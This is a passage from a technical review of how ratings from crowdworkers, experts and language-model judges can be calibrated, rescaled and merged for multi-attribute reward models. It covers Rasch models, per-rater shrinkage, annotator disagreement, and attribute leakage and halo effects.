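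Most of the judges could partly tell which responses were better. In 25 of the 33 set-ups, they ordered at least 60% of pairs the way the workers did, counting ties as half. But the share of responses they found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

Isotonic calibration reduced the average error to 0.003 points or less for each of the 32 set-ups with nearly complete scores, but it did little to improve predictions of individual ratings. After calibration, the best judge explained 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, with a typical error of 1.85 points. Guessing the average rating every time would have been almost as accurate, since the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94. Some of the error comes from the workers, because people differ and each response had only one rating. These data can't separate that noise from the judges' mistakes.

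Calibration also left many of the acceptance shares wrong. When Lyu and Thompson counted calibrated scores of 7 or more, the typical judge's share was still off by 10.7 percentage points, down from 24.0 without calibration. This happens because calibrated scores are predicted averages, which bunch together. For example, a judge that gives every response the training average of 6.92 has almost no average error, but its scores never reach 7, so its acceptance share is 0%.

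The remedy is to calibrate the quantity that matters. Lyu and Thompson replaced each worker's rating with a 1 if it was at least 7 and a 0 otherwise, fitted the isotonic function to those, and averaged the resulting probabilities. The error in the overall share fell to 0.1 points or less. (A constant probability did equally well, so getting the share right doesn't show that a judge knows anything.)

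This study is about judges, but regression heads also predict averages, so the same problem should arise with them. If a developer calibrates a safety head to experts' average ratings and discards every response it scores below 0.7, the share discarded probably won't match the share the experts would have scored below 0.7.

Flexible calibration methods also need more labels. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested ways of combining verdicts from seven judges. They compared simple methods with a table that stores a separate prediction for each pattern of verdicts. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those 16. With only about a hundred anchors, it is usually sensible to start with a constant or a straight line.

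### Rasch and item response models

Linear equating handles two sources at a time. With many raters, each of whom has seen only some of the responses, it is easier to estimate everything together. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Sunkavalli used alongside raw averages, does this by giving each rater a severity. For response $n$, rater $j$ and attribute $d$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \tau_k,$$

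where $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on the attribute, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from $k-1$ to $k$.

A rater of severity 0 might be equally likely to give an essay either of two neighbouring scores. In the audit, Llama 3.3 had a severity of −0.38, so if it gave that essay one of those two scores, it would pick the higher one 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a severity of 2.34 and would pick the higher one 9% of the time.

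Raters don't all have to see the same responses. If crowdworkers and a language model rate some of the same responses, and the language model and experts rate others in common, a statistical model can compare crowdworkers with experts through the language model's ratings. Without such a chain, it can't separate the raters' severity from the quality of the responses. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, as ArmoRM used them, have no chain between them.

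The Rasch model gives each rater a severity but assumes that all raters separate good responses from bad ones equally sharply. It fit the audit data poorly enough that Sunkavalli treated it as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against raw averages.

Other item response models add a slope. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses one to address a problem with Bradley-Terry scores, which have a separate zero point and unit for each prompt. The application is search, where a language-model judge compares documents that might answer a query.

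To link the queries, they had the judge answer the same five yes-or-no questions about documents from all of them, such as whether a document directly answers the query. Here the questions are the anchors. The chance that a document with Bradley-Terry score $r$ on query $j$ gets a yes to question $c$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c\,(\tau_j\,r + \alpha_j - \beta_c)\big).$$

The difficulty $\beta_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ of a question are the same for every query. The slope $\tau_j$ and offset $\alpha_j$ convert the scores for one query to the common scale. They are different quantities from the Rasch model's $\tau_k$ and $\alpha_j$.

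For the question about direct answers, $\gamma$ was 1.16 and $\beta$ was 0.71. The slopes mostly ranged from 0.86 to 2.72. With an offset of 0, a raw score of 1 means a 54% chance of a yes on a question with a slope at the low end of that range and a 91% chance on one at the high end.

The conversion raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80, which suggests that it works. The order of documents within a query stayed the same, as it must when every slope is positive.

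A developer could try the same method with a Bradley-Terry safety head, asking five fixed questions about a sample of responses to each prompt. This would be expensive for a large set of prompts, and Schmidt and colleagues tested it only on search results. But it would give a fixed safety cut-off roughly the same meaning on every prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't do.

### A separate line for each rater

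If raters have stable identities in the data, a developer can leave the reward model alone and learn how each rater converts its scores into ratings. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a line for each rater $j$:

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\,\hat r(x_i) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji},$$

where $\hat r(x_i)$ is the reward model's score for response $i$ and $s_{ji}$ is the rater's own score. The slope $\alpha_j$ captures how widely the rater spreads scores, and the offset $\beta_j$ captures severity.

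With only a few ratings from each person, these lines are unreliable. Raj therefore *shrinks* each one towards the average line. For the slope, the formula is

$$\tilde\alpha_j = \omega_j\,\hat\alpha_j + (1-\omega_j)\,\bar\alpha, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\hat\alpha_j$ is the rater's own estimated slope, $\bar\alpha$ is the average slope, $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes between raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. The method estimates offsets the same way. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for raters' true offsets and 20 for single ratings, and a rater has scored five responses an average of 18 points lower than expected. Then $V_j = 400/5 = 80$ and $\omega_j = 100/180 = 0.56$, so the method estimates this rater's severity at 10 points instead of 18. After fifty ratings with the same average gap, the estimate would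 be 17.

Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, using a single line for everyone gave an error of 25.5 points on held-out scores. Shrunken individual lines reduced the error to 23.3 points, an improvement of 8.58%, compared with 7.02% without shrinkage. On PluriHarms, a set of ratings of how harmful AI outputs are, the gain from shrinkage was 9.66%.

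Most of the PRISM gain came from correcting for severity. Correcting only the offsets gave a 7.46% gain, and correcting only the slopes gave 0.74%. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and at around three it did worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of raters. The method pulls its estimates furthest towards the average for raters with few ratings, which makes them less accurate for those who really are unusual.

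The share of pairs the model ordered correctly was the same with or without the individual lines (68.34%), because a line with a positive slope can't change which of two responses scores higher.

Raters in this method don't have to rate the same responses, because the reward model's score provides a common scale. But if a rater mostly asks about medicine and the reward model overrates medical answers, that rater will seem harsher than they are.

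PEBS adjusts one score to match individual people, so it doesn't test merging sources. A developer could treat each source as a rater, but shrinkage would then barely change the estimates, because a source with 30,000 ratings has a tiny $V_j$ and so an $\omega_j$ close to 1. Eight sources are also too few to estimate $\tau^2$ well.

Raj's one experiment with attribute heads used HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, grouped by prompt instead of by rater. The correction reduced error by 42% with one base model but increased it by 171% with Llama 3 and by 110% with another model. Because of the grouping, this isn't direct evidence about rater severity, but it shows that the correction can greatly increase error.

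Choices have a counterpart to these individual lines. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, had eight psychiatric experts score the possible answers to ambiguous clinical questions, and turned the scores into pairwise preferences. They then fitted

$$P(i \succ j \mid a) = \sigma\big(\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i-\beta_j)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the value of an answer and $\alpha_a$ is the scale parameter of expert $a$. The offset $\gamma_a$ is harder to justify. Swapping the two answers ought to turn a 70% preference into a 30% one, and the formula does that only when $\gamma_a$ is 0.

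### A merged model from speech research

Speech researchers have trained single models on merged ratings from separate tests, correcting for each test's scale within the model. They need the correction because scores from different tests can be misaligned. *SA-SSL-MOS* (2026) reports that, for this reason, a model trained on one dataset's ratings had a high squared error on a second dataset, even though it ranked the recordings well. Three passes of training on the second dataset's ratings reduced the problem considerably.

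Pieper and Voran's AlignNet has two parts. A large network listens to a recording and produces one quality score, $q(x)$. A very small network, the aligner, takes that score and the name of a dataset, and predicts what listeners in that dataset's test would have said:

$$\hat y_d = A_d\big(q(x)\big).$$

If the same recording scored 2 in one test and 4 in another, the large network can give it one score and the aligner can convert that score to 2 or 4. Without an aligner, the network would have to predict about 3, which is wrong for both tests. The aligner must leave scores unchanged for one reference dataset, which fixes the scale. With about 1,100 parameters, against 1.2 million in the large network, the aligner is too small to learn much about audio.

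Pieper and Voran tried this on nine small datasets and four large ones. On the small datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across all the test recordings was 0.77 with simple merging and 0.87 with their full method. On the large ones, the full method raised the correlation from 0.88 to 0.94.

The aligner accounts for only part of the improvement. The full method also trained on the reference dataset alone before adding the rest, and that step by itself gave 0.84 on the small datasets and 0.94 on the large ones. So the aligner added 0.03 on the small datasets and nothing on the large ones. It also received the dataset name for every test recording, which a recording from a new source would lack. *Unseen but not Unknown* (2026) tests how learned alignments affect predictions for datasets that were absent from training.

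An aligner would be useful in reward models because it could let similar attributes share a head. A single helpfulness head, trained on both HelpSteer's and UltraFeedback's ratings, could replace ArmoRM's two and still predict a different score for each source.

These datasets have few recordings in common, if any, so the alignment depends on the network's ability to detect similar quality in different recordings. If HelpSteer's prompts were harder than UltraFeedback's in some way that the network didn't detect, the aligner would treat the resulting difference in ratings as a difference in annotator severity. Pieper and Voran also merged ratings of "naturalness", "acceptability" and "quality", which they describe as related but not identical. That may do little harm for speech, but helpfulness and safety can conflict, and an aligner that treated them as one quality on two scales would produce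 meaningless scores.

### Where to apply the correction

A developer can apply a linear map to the ratings before training or to the head's scores afterwards. The results are identical for a linear head with a constant term on a frozen language model. If training on the sources also updates the language model, the choice matters, because stretching a source's ratings increases the model's errors on that source and therefore the source's influence on the shared features.

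A developer could put ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads on a common scale without anchor ratings by running both on the same thousand responses and matching the averages and standard deviations of their scores. This would be a reasonable first correction, but it matches the heads' predictions rather than the annotators' ratings. The less accurate head produces more tightly bunched scores, so matching the standard deviations would stretch its errors along with everything else. If either head is extrapolating to unfamiliar prompts, the match will include that error too. Real ratings of even thirty or a hundred of those responses would show whether the match is any good.

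None of these methods gives helpfulness and safety a common unit. Anchors can establish that a crowdworker's 3 and a judge's 8 mean the same level of helpfulness, but they can't establish how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of safety.

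## Disagreements that rescaling cannot remove

Suppose crowdworkers and experts rate three responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The table shows the crowdworkers' average ratings and two possible sets of expert averages.

| Response | Crowdworkers | Experts, same order | Experts, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |

If crowdworkers rate responses A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, and experts rate them as 0, 1 and 3, the experts are stricter about A and B but both groups rank the responses in the same order. A function that maps 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and 3 to 3 converts the crowdworkers' ratings exactly into the experts' ratings.

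If the experts gave 1, 3 and 2, the function would have to turn 2 into 3 and 3 into 2. No increasing function can do that, because it would keep C above B. Reversing the scale would put B above C, but it would also put A above both. Isotonic calibration, which allows ties, would give B and C 2.5 each, although neither group rated them equal. The same limit applies when annotators make choices instead of giving ratings, since a positive scale parameter changes the size of a learned gap but never its sign.

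One reversed pair is weak evidence that the groups disagree, though, because ratings contain random error, and two crowdworkers will also sometimes put B and C in different orders. Before a developer concludes that experts and crowdworkers disagree, it helps to know how well the raters within each group agree with each other.

### Agreement within one population

HelpSteer2 had at least three annotators per response, so Wang and colleagues could measure this. They used the quadratic weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

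$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if their ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A clash between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. (Kappa also falls when annotators differ only in severity, so it isn't a pure measure of whether they agree on the order.)

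| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The low agreement figures for coherence overstate how much annotators disagreed, because nearly all of the responses were coherent and there was little variation to agree about. The published standard deviations suggest that two annotators in the final dataset typically differed by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 points on coherence, and by about the same on helpfulness.

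Some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines. For example, annotators had been unsure whether coherence should take earlier turns into account and how to rate helpfulness when the prompt was unclear. Settling such questions improves the ratings without discarding any. But Scale AI also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most of the up to five each response had. The final filter dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart.

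Keeping only the closest three ratings raises kappa whether or not the discarded ones were mistakes. Suppose three annotators rate a response 1, 4 and 4 for helpfulness. Because these ratings are more than two points apart, two more annotators rate the response and give it 0 and 3. The closest three ratings are 3, 4 and 4, which average 3.7 and look like a consensus. All five ratings average 2.4, and two annotators thought the response was unhelpful.

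HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) shows the effect most clearly because it reports agreement on the same set of choices before and after filtering, with no re-annotation in between. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw choices. It rose to 0.843 after keeping only the three closest annotations for each pair and dropping pairs that still had a wide spread, and to 0.878 after also dropping pairs with an average preference near zero.

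Agreement figures calculated after filtering are a poor guide to whether experts agree more than other people. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.894 for science prompts and 0.897 for code, both rated by specialists, and 0.896 for general prompts, rated by people with no special qualification. All three were calculated after the same kind of filtering, which would have hidden most of any difference between the two groups.

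### Whether filtering removes mistakes

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed the individual HelpSteer2 annotations, including those on samples that the released dataset leaves out. They found that in 24% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. They then labelled the causes in samples of these disagreements, often finding more than one per pair. Verbosity played a part in 44%, formatting in 32%, and aesthetic taste and ambiguous prompts in 22% each. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, played a part in 24%.

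In one pair from another dataset, both responses answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. An annotator who prefers the shorter response hasn't made a mistake.

The samples were small, and the people labelling the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6). Still, a filter based on spread probably removes a good deal of legitimate disagreement along with the errors, because spread alone doesn't distinguish the two.

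The disagreement then disappears from the reward model too. Zhang and colleagues trained a regression model on combined HelpSteer2 labels and measured the gap it predicted between two responses. The gap averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. When annotators had strong but opposing preferences, it averaged 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear win than to the gap for a tie. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in an older reward model, which they tested on 150 pairs in *Beyond the Binary*. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with estimates of how many people would prefer each response when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several.

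Annotators can also rate something they have no opinion about, and such a rating is neither a mistake nor a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite political surveys from the 1960s in which people who answered the same question months apart gave almost random answers, apparently because they had no opinion and were being polite. The researchers looked for inconsistent annotators in the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100.

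In principle, this filter is better than HelpSteer2's because it removes annotators who disagree with themselves and keeps those who consistently disagree with everyone else. It requires the same annotator to rate the same item more than once, and few datasets include such repeat ratings. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded by physicians, no physician graded a case twice, so *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) could not separate a physician's settled view from a momentary slip.

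Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the attribute differently. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Even if each person were perfectly consistent, averaging their ratings would mix three attributes under one name.

### Crowdworkers and experts on the same responses

MultiPref is the most useful public dataset for comparing crowdworkers with experts. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

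In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie. Jha describes 9.2% as a lower bound, because pairs on which everyone in a group agrees are probably easier.

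That isn't enough to show that experts have different standards. Suppose each pair has one response that every annotator, expert or not, has an 80% chance of picking, and nobody calls a tie. The members of each group will agree among themselves on 46% of pairs, and on 11% of those the two groups will pick opposite winners by chance. The real annotators were probably noisier, since the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs.

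A fairer test compares disagreement between the groups with disagreement inside them. Psychologists have long used a formula that estimates how two averages would correlate if each group had unlimited raters:

$$\rho_{\text{true}} = \frac{\rho_{EC}}{\sqrt{\rho_{EE}\,\rho_{CC}}}.$$

$\rho_{EC}$, $\rho_{EE}$ and $\rho_{CC}$ are the correlations between one expert and one crowdworker, between two experts, and between two crowdworkers. If these are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.73. The correlation of 0.4 overstates the disagreement between the groups, but 0.73 is still well below 1, and no linear rescaling would close that gap. If $\rho_{EC}$ were 0.55, the estimate would be 1.00, and a developer could treat the experts and crowdworkers as measuring the same thing. The calculation needs two raters from each group on the same responses, which MultiPref has and most merged datasets lack.

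Two groups of annotators can disagree on individual pairs and still agree on average. When Jha ranked the six language models that had written the MultiPref responses, the experts' and the crowdworkers' verdicts produced the same ranking. But a reward model learns from each pair separately, so disagreements on individual pairs can still affect its training.

Jha also had three language models judge a sample of the pairs. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown, and response order was a larger problem, since the judges reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Still, the gap in agreement suggests that a language model isn't a neutral substitute for human raters in general.

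### Experts and language models

Medicine has the most evidence here. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of responses to 25 prompts in their own field. A language-model judge picked the same response as the dietitians 68% of the time and as the psychologists 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The judge dates from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date.

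More recent studies disagree about how closely language models match expert raters. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that strong models marking clinical answers came close to an individual physician's level of agreement. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of an assistant for maternal health, a language model judge's ratings of communication quality had a weighted kappa of just 0.045 with those of medical professionals. The professionals hardly agreed with one another on that attribute either, so the judge had little expert consensus to match.

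The choice of attribute probably explains much of this. A review of the field in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five language-model judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining the judges into a jury helped only a little. So a developer who has checked a language model against experts on correctness can't assume it will match them as well on tone.

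Some apparent conflicts are differences in strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 responses dealt appropriately with uncertainty. One approved 52% of them and the other 70%, while four language models had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points above the stricter clinician's. A judge that approves everything the stricter clinician does, plus some borderline cases, may rank the responses in the same order, in which case raising its cut-off would remove the difference. Approval rates alone can't show whether this is the case, so a developer would have to check which responses each judge approved.

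### Agreement among language models

Language models also disagree with one another, so a developer cannot treat them as one population. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 open-weight models score responses from three datasets and calculated the correlation between every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.49 on both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. Shifting or stretching a model's scores leaves these correlations unchanged, so they are not affected by differences in severity or linear differences in how much of the scale each model uses.

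Acharya and colleagues attribute the higher figure to GPT-4's labeling of UltraFeedback. In their view, models trained on similar rubrics converge on similar scores, whereas HelpSteer's human annotators produce more genuine variation.

This is hard to accept as it stands, because the correlations don't use the datasets' original labels. The same 13 models did the scoring each time, and only the responses, attributes and rubric changed. Familiarity with UltraFeedback's rubric might play some part, but a simpler explanation is that its responses differed more in quality, which raises the correlation even if the judges are no more reliable. With equally noisy judges, a spread in quality about 1.6 times as wide would be enough to raise it from 0.49 to 0.71. UltraFeedback's responses came from a deliberately varied set of models, while HelpSteer2's were nearly all coherent, so the coherence scores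 may have lowered HelpSteer2's average correlation.

The HelpSteer3 figure also rests on only 100 samples with a single score each, and the released data count the models' unreadable outputs as zeros. These numbers do not establish that language models agree more about UltraFeedback's attributes than about HelpSteer's, but they do show that a set of language models cannot be treated as one rater. Acharya and colleagues calculate from the same correlations that a jury of such models is equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2 independent judges. This underestimates the jury, because the formula counts agreement as redundancy even when the judges agree because they are right. Two judges who were always right would have a correlation of 1.

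### Seeing differently and weighing differently

Two raters can order responses differently because they see different qualities in them, or because they see the same qualities but weigh them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these perception and prioritization. In the study, 21 language models chose between the responses in 50,013 pairs and separately judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or humour.

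For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 of the models split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 rated plan B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight rated plan A more insightful. The models apparently split on the overall choice because they weighted the two attributes differently.

To estimate such priorities, Cao and colleagues fitted a formula to each judge $j$:

$$P(j \text{ prefers A}) = \sigma\big(b_j + w_j^{\top} d\big).$$

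The vector $d$ shows which response has more of each attribute, and $w_j$ holds the judge's weights. In a simplified version of the workout example, a judge with weight 2 on insight and 1 on specificity picks A 73% of the time, and a judge with the weights swapped picks it 27% of the time. Cao and colleagues split each judge's data in half and found that the fitted weights were stable (a reliability of at least 0.91), but the weights of different judges had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.61.

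The judges' perceptions of the attributes were much more alike. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven human raters showed the same pattern, although on just 23 hand-picked cases. Some of the agreement comes from the method, which left out many of the hard comparisons by counting only those where both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places.

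The average also hides low agreement on the attributes where agreement matters most. Among judges who picked different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct. On the last two attributes, the judges often reached different conclusions, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

If two sources differ mainly in their priorities, a developer can build a merged reward vector by combining their ratings of narrow attributes and setting the weights openly. By changing only the weights, Cao and colleagues raised all 21 judges' agreement with a set of reference labels, from 66.5% to 72.0% on average. This approach works less well for an attribute like helpfulness, because HelpSteer's annotators have already weighed correctness, clarity and other attributes before they rate it. Two populations that agree on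 every narrow attribute can still rank responses differently on helpfulness.

### What annotators say they weigh

NVIDIA also required annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference to explain in writing why they preferred one response over another, in a sentence or two for the later dataset. Some of the annotators' criteria came from their instructions. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told coding annotators to check that the code had enough comments and followed established style, and told multilingual annotators to mark down responses in the wrong language. Annotators with other instructions might have ranked the same responses differently.

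The written reasons did not help predict choices in one test. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification and then name the better response, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. The same model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0%. The reasons may be incomplete, or writing them may be harder for the model than only naming the better response.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that annotators' stated reasons partly explain their choices. Its method finds recurring differences between paired responses without using annotators' explanations. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four differences found for that pair, compared with 33.3% for four picked at random from the other differences.

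### Preferences that conflict between datasets

Movva and colleagues then compared datasets. In 10,000 response pairs from each dataset, they used a language model to identify which response had more of a given feature, such as jokes. They then estimated how much that feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

The same feature often helped a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. An informal tone helped on LMArena and hurt in PRISM. HH-RLHF's annotators marked down responses that went along with violent or illegal requests (by 14 percentage points), while LMArena visitors' strongest preference was against refusals (by 31 points).

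Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets with conflicting preferences may cancel those preferences out or change a model in unexpected ways. A single head trained on both Reddit and HH-RLHF would learn a compromise between their preferences about jokes, which is another reason to use separate heads, as ArmoRM does.

But the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so these results don't prove that the people disagree. The same person might vote for a joke in a Reddit thread and against one in a reply to someone asking for medical help. In Community Alignment, another of the datasets, mentioning sustainability cut a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Separating differences between people from differences between prompts requires ratings of the same responses.

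### A better measure or a different standard

When experts and crowdworkers order the same responses differently, a developer can treat the experts' ratings as more accurate. This makes sense if the attribute has a right answer. If a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a pharmacist who notices is right even if a hundred crowdworkers miss it. The language models in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, but that doesn't show the crowdworkers were right, since both may have missed the same errors. On this view, the crowdworkers' ratings are a cheap proxy for the experts', and the developer should use them only to the extent that they predict the experts' ratings.

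The other reading is that each group has its own legitimate standard. Szymanski and colleagues asked dietitians which response would be easier for an average person to understand. An average person is arguably the better judge of that, and a dietitian's training may get in the way. The same goes for how long an answer should be, or whether a joke is welcome. Treating the experts as correct on these questions would count differences in taste as errors, and the reward model would learn the preferences of people who will rarely use the system.

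A developer may not want to follow a preference even when it is real. LMArena's visitors seem to sincerely dislike refusals, but a reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on their votes picked the safe response only 8.9% of the time on a test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this dislike showed most clearly raised the score to 46.2%, with no loss of accuracy elsewhere. This change overruled the voters, as Movva and colleagues acknowledged, rather than correcting measurement error.

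The right reading of a disagreement can differ between attributes in the same vector. "Correctness" should be rated by the people most likely to know the answer, and "clarity" by the people who will read it. "Helpfulness" is partly a matter of both, so neither group's ratings can replace the other's. Keeping a separate head for each group is the more honest choice, though the developer must then decide how much weight each group gets.

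## When a score for one attribute carries another

Separate heads are useful only if each one measures the attribute it is named for. A head called "honesty" might give higher scores to long responses, or to responses in a certain style, whether or not they are honest. *Attribute leakage* means that a head named for one attribute responds to another attribute, or to traces of the source that supplied its ratings.

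Leakage is easy to confuse with a real correlation between attributes. A response full of factual errors is usually unhelpful too, so accurate correctness and helpfulness heads will often agree. Distinguishing leakage from real correlation requires changing one attribute while holding the other fixed. If padding a correct answer with two paragraphs of true but needless background raises its correctness score, the correctness head is leaking, because the answer is no more correct than before. A rise in the helpfulness score after someone corrects a wrong date is not leakage, because the correction made the response more helpful.

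### Correlations in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

A natural place to start is how strongly the ratings themselves are correlated. Wang and colleagues report the correlation of each attribute with helpfulness in both of NVIDIA's datasets:

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

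HelpSteer2 concludes from the last two rows that verbosity and complexity influenced its annotators less than they influenced HelpSteer's. But the prompts, responses, annotators and rating procedure all changed between the two datasets, so the difference may have other causes. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks with documents attached, and averaged about 2,500 characters. HelpSteer2's came mostly from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and averaged about 700. A single model wrote HelpSteer's responses, while several generations of models and some human writers wrote HelpSteer2's.

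The new responses could explain the drop for verbosity without any change in the annotators. HelpSteer's responses averaged about 500 characters, and many may have been short enough that a little more detail would have made them more helpful. HelpSteer2's averaged about 1,500, and extra detail may no longer have helped at that length. To separate the two explanations, both groups of annotators would have to rate the same responses.

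The rise for correctness could come partly from averaging several ratings, which removes random error and so tends to raise correlations. But 0.94 is higher than averaging alone can easily explain. In the final dataset, two annotators' ratings of either attribute had an agreement of about 0.79. If that figure is treated as a correlation, the average of three ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{3\times0.79}{1+2\times0.79}\approx0.92.$$

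If an annotator's errors about helpfulness were independent of the same annotator's errors about correctness, the correlation between the two averages could not exceed 0.92, even if the attributes were identical. The observed correlation is slightly higher, so the errors are probably related, but the gap is small and the calculation is rough, so this is more a hint than a finding. The errors could be related without any bias, because an annotator who misses a mistake can reasonably find the response helpful. The other explanation is a halo effect, in which an annotator's opinion of one attribute influences their score for the other.

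### Halo

*Halo* is the influence of a rater's overall impression on ratings of separate attributes. In the best-known kind, people tend to assume that attractive people are also kind, intelligent and successful. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds a version of this in AI-generated images, which people rank higher when the faces are more attractive. Reward models trained on such preferences pick up the bias, as do the image generators then trained on those rewards. This is good evidence that halo can pass from raters to a reward model, although it comes from images and overall preferences, not from text with separate attributes.

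In the essay audit, Sunkavalli compared halo in language models and people. A Rasch model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the attribute. Halo is measured by subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones and averaging the correlations between attributes in the differences. A high average means that a rater who is more generous than predicted about an essay's grammar tends to be more generous than predicted about its argument too.

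| Comparison | Language models | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Models on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | 0.26 (average) | 0.15 (average) |
| Both on English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Both on English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The first row shows the comparison Sunkavalli planned in advance, which seemed to show more halo in the models. When the models and people rated the same essays on the same attributes, the result reversed, and no model showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters scored between 0.00 and 0.26 analysed alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 analysed together with the models. Sunkavalli considers the question open, which seems right.

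When six of the cheaper models scored the same essays again with a separate request for each attribute, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. UltraFeedback already had GPT-4 score one attribute per request, whereas HelpSteer's annotators gave each response all five ratings together.

Separate requests don't fully solve the problem, though. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that was asked only how relevant a summary was, but wrote in its reasoning that the summary was "somewhat disjointed", which concerns coherence.

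To measure how much this affects scores, they took texts with the same human score for one attribute, such as relevance, and split them into two groups. The texts' scores for other attributes were similar to their relevance score in the first group and quite different from it in the second. A judge that rates relevance independently should match the human relevance scores about equally well in both groups, but one that mixes in other attributes will do worse in the second, where those attributes are misleading.

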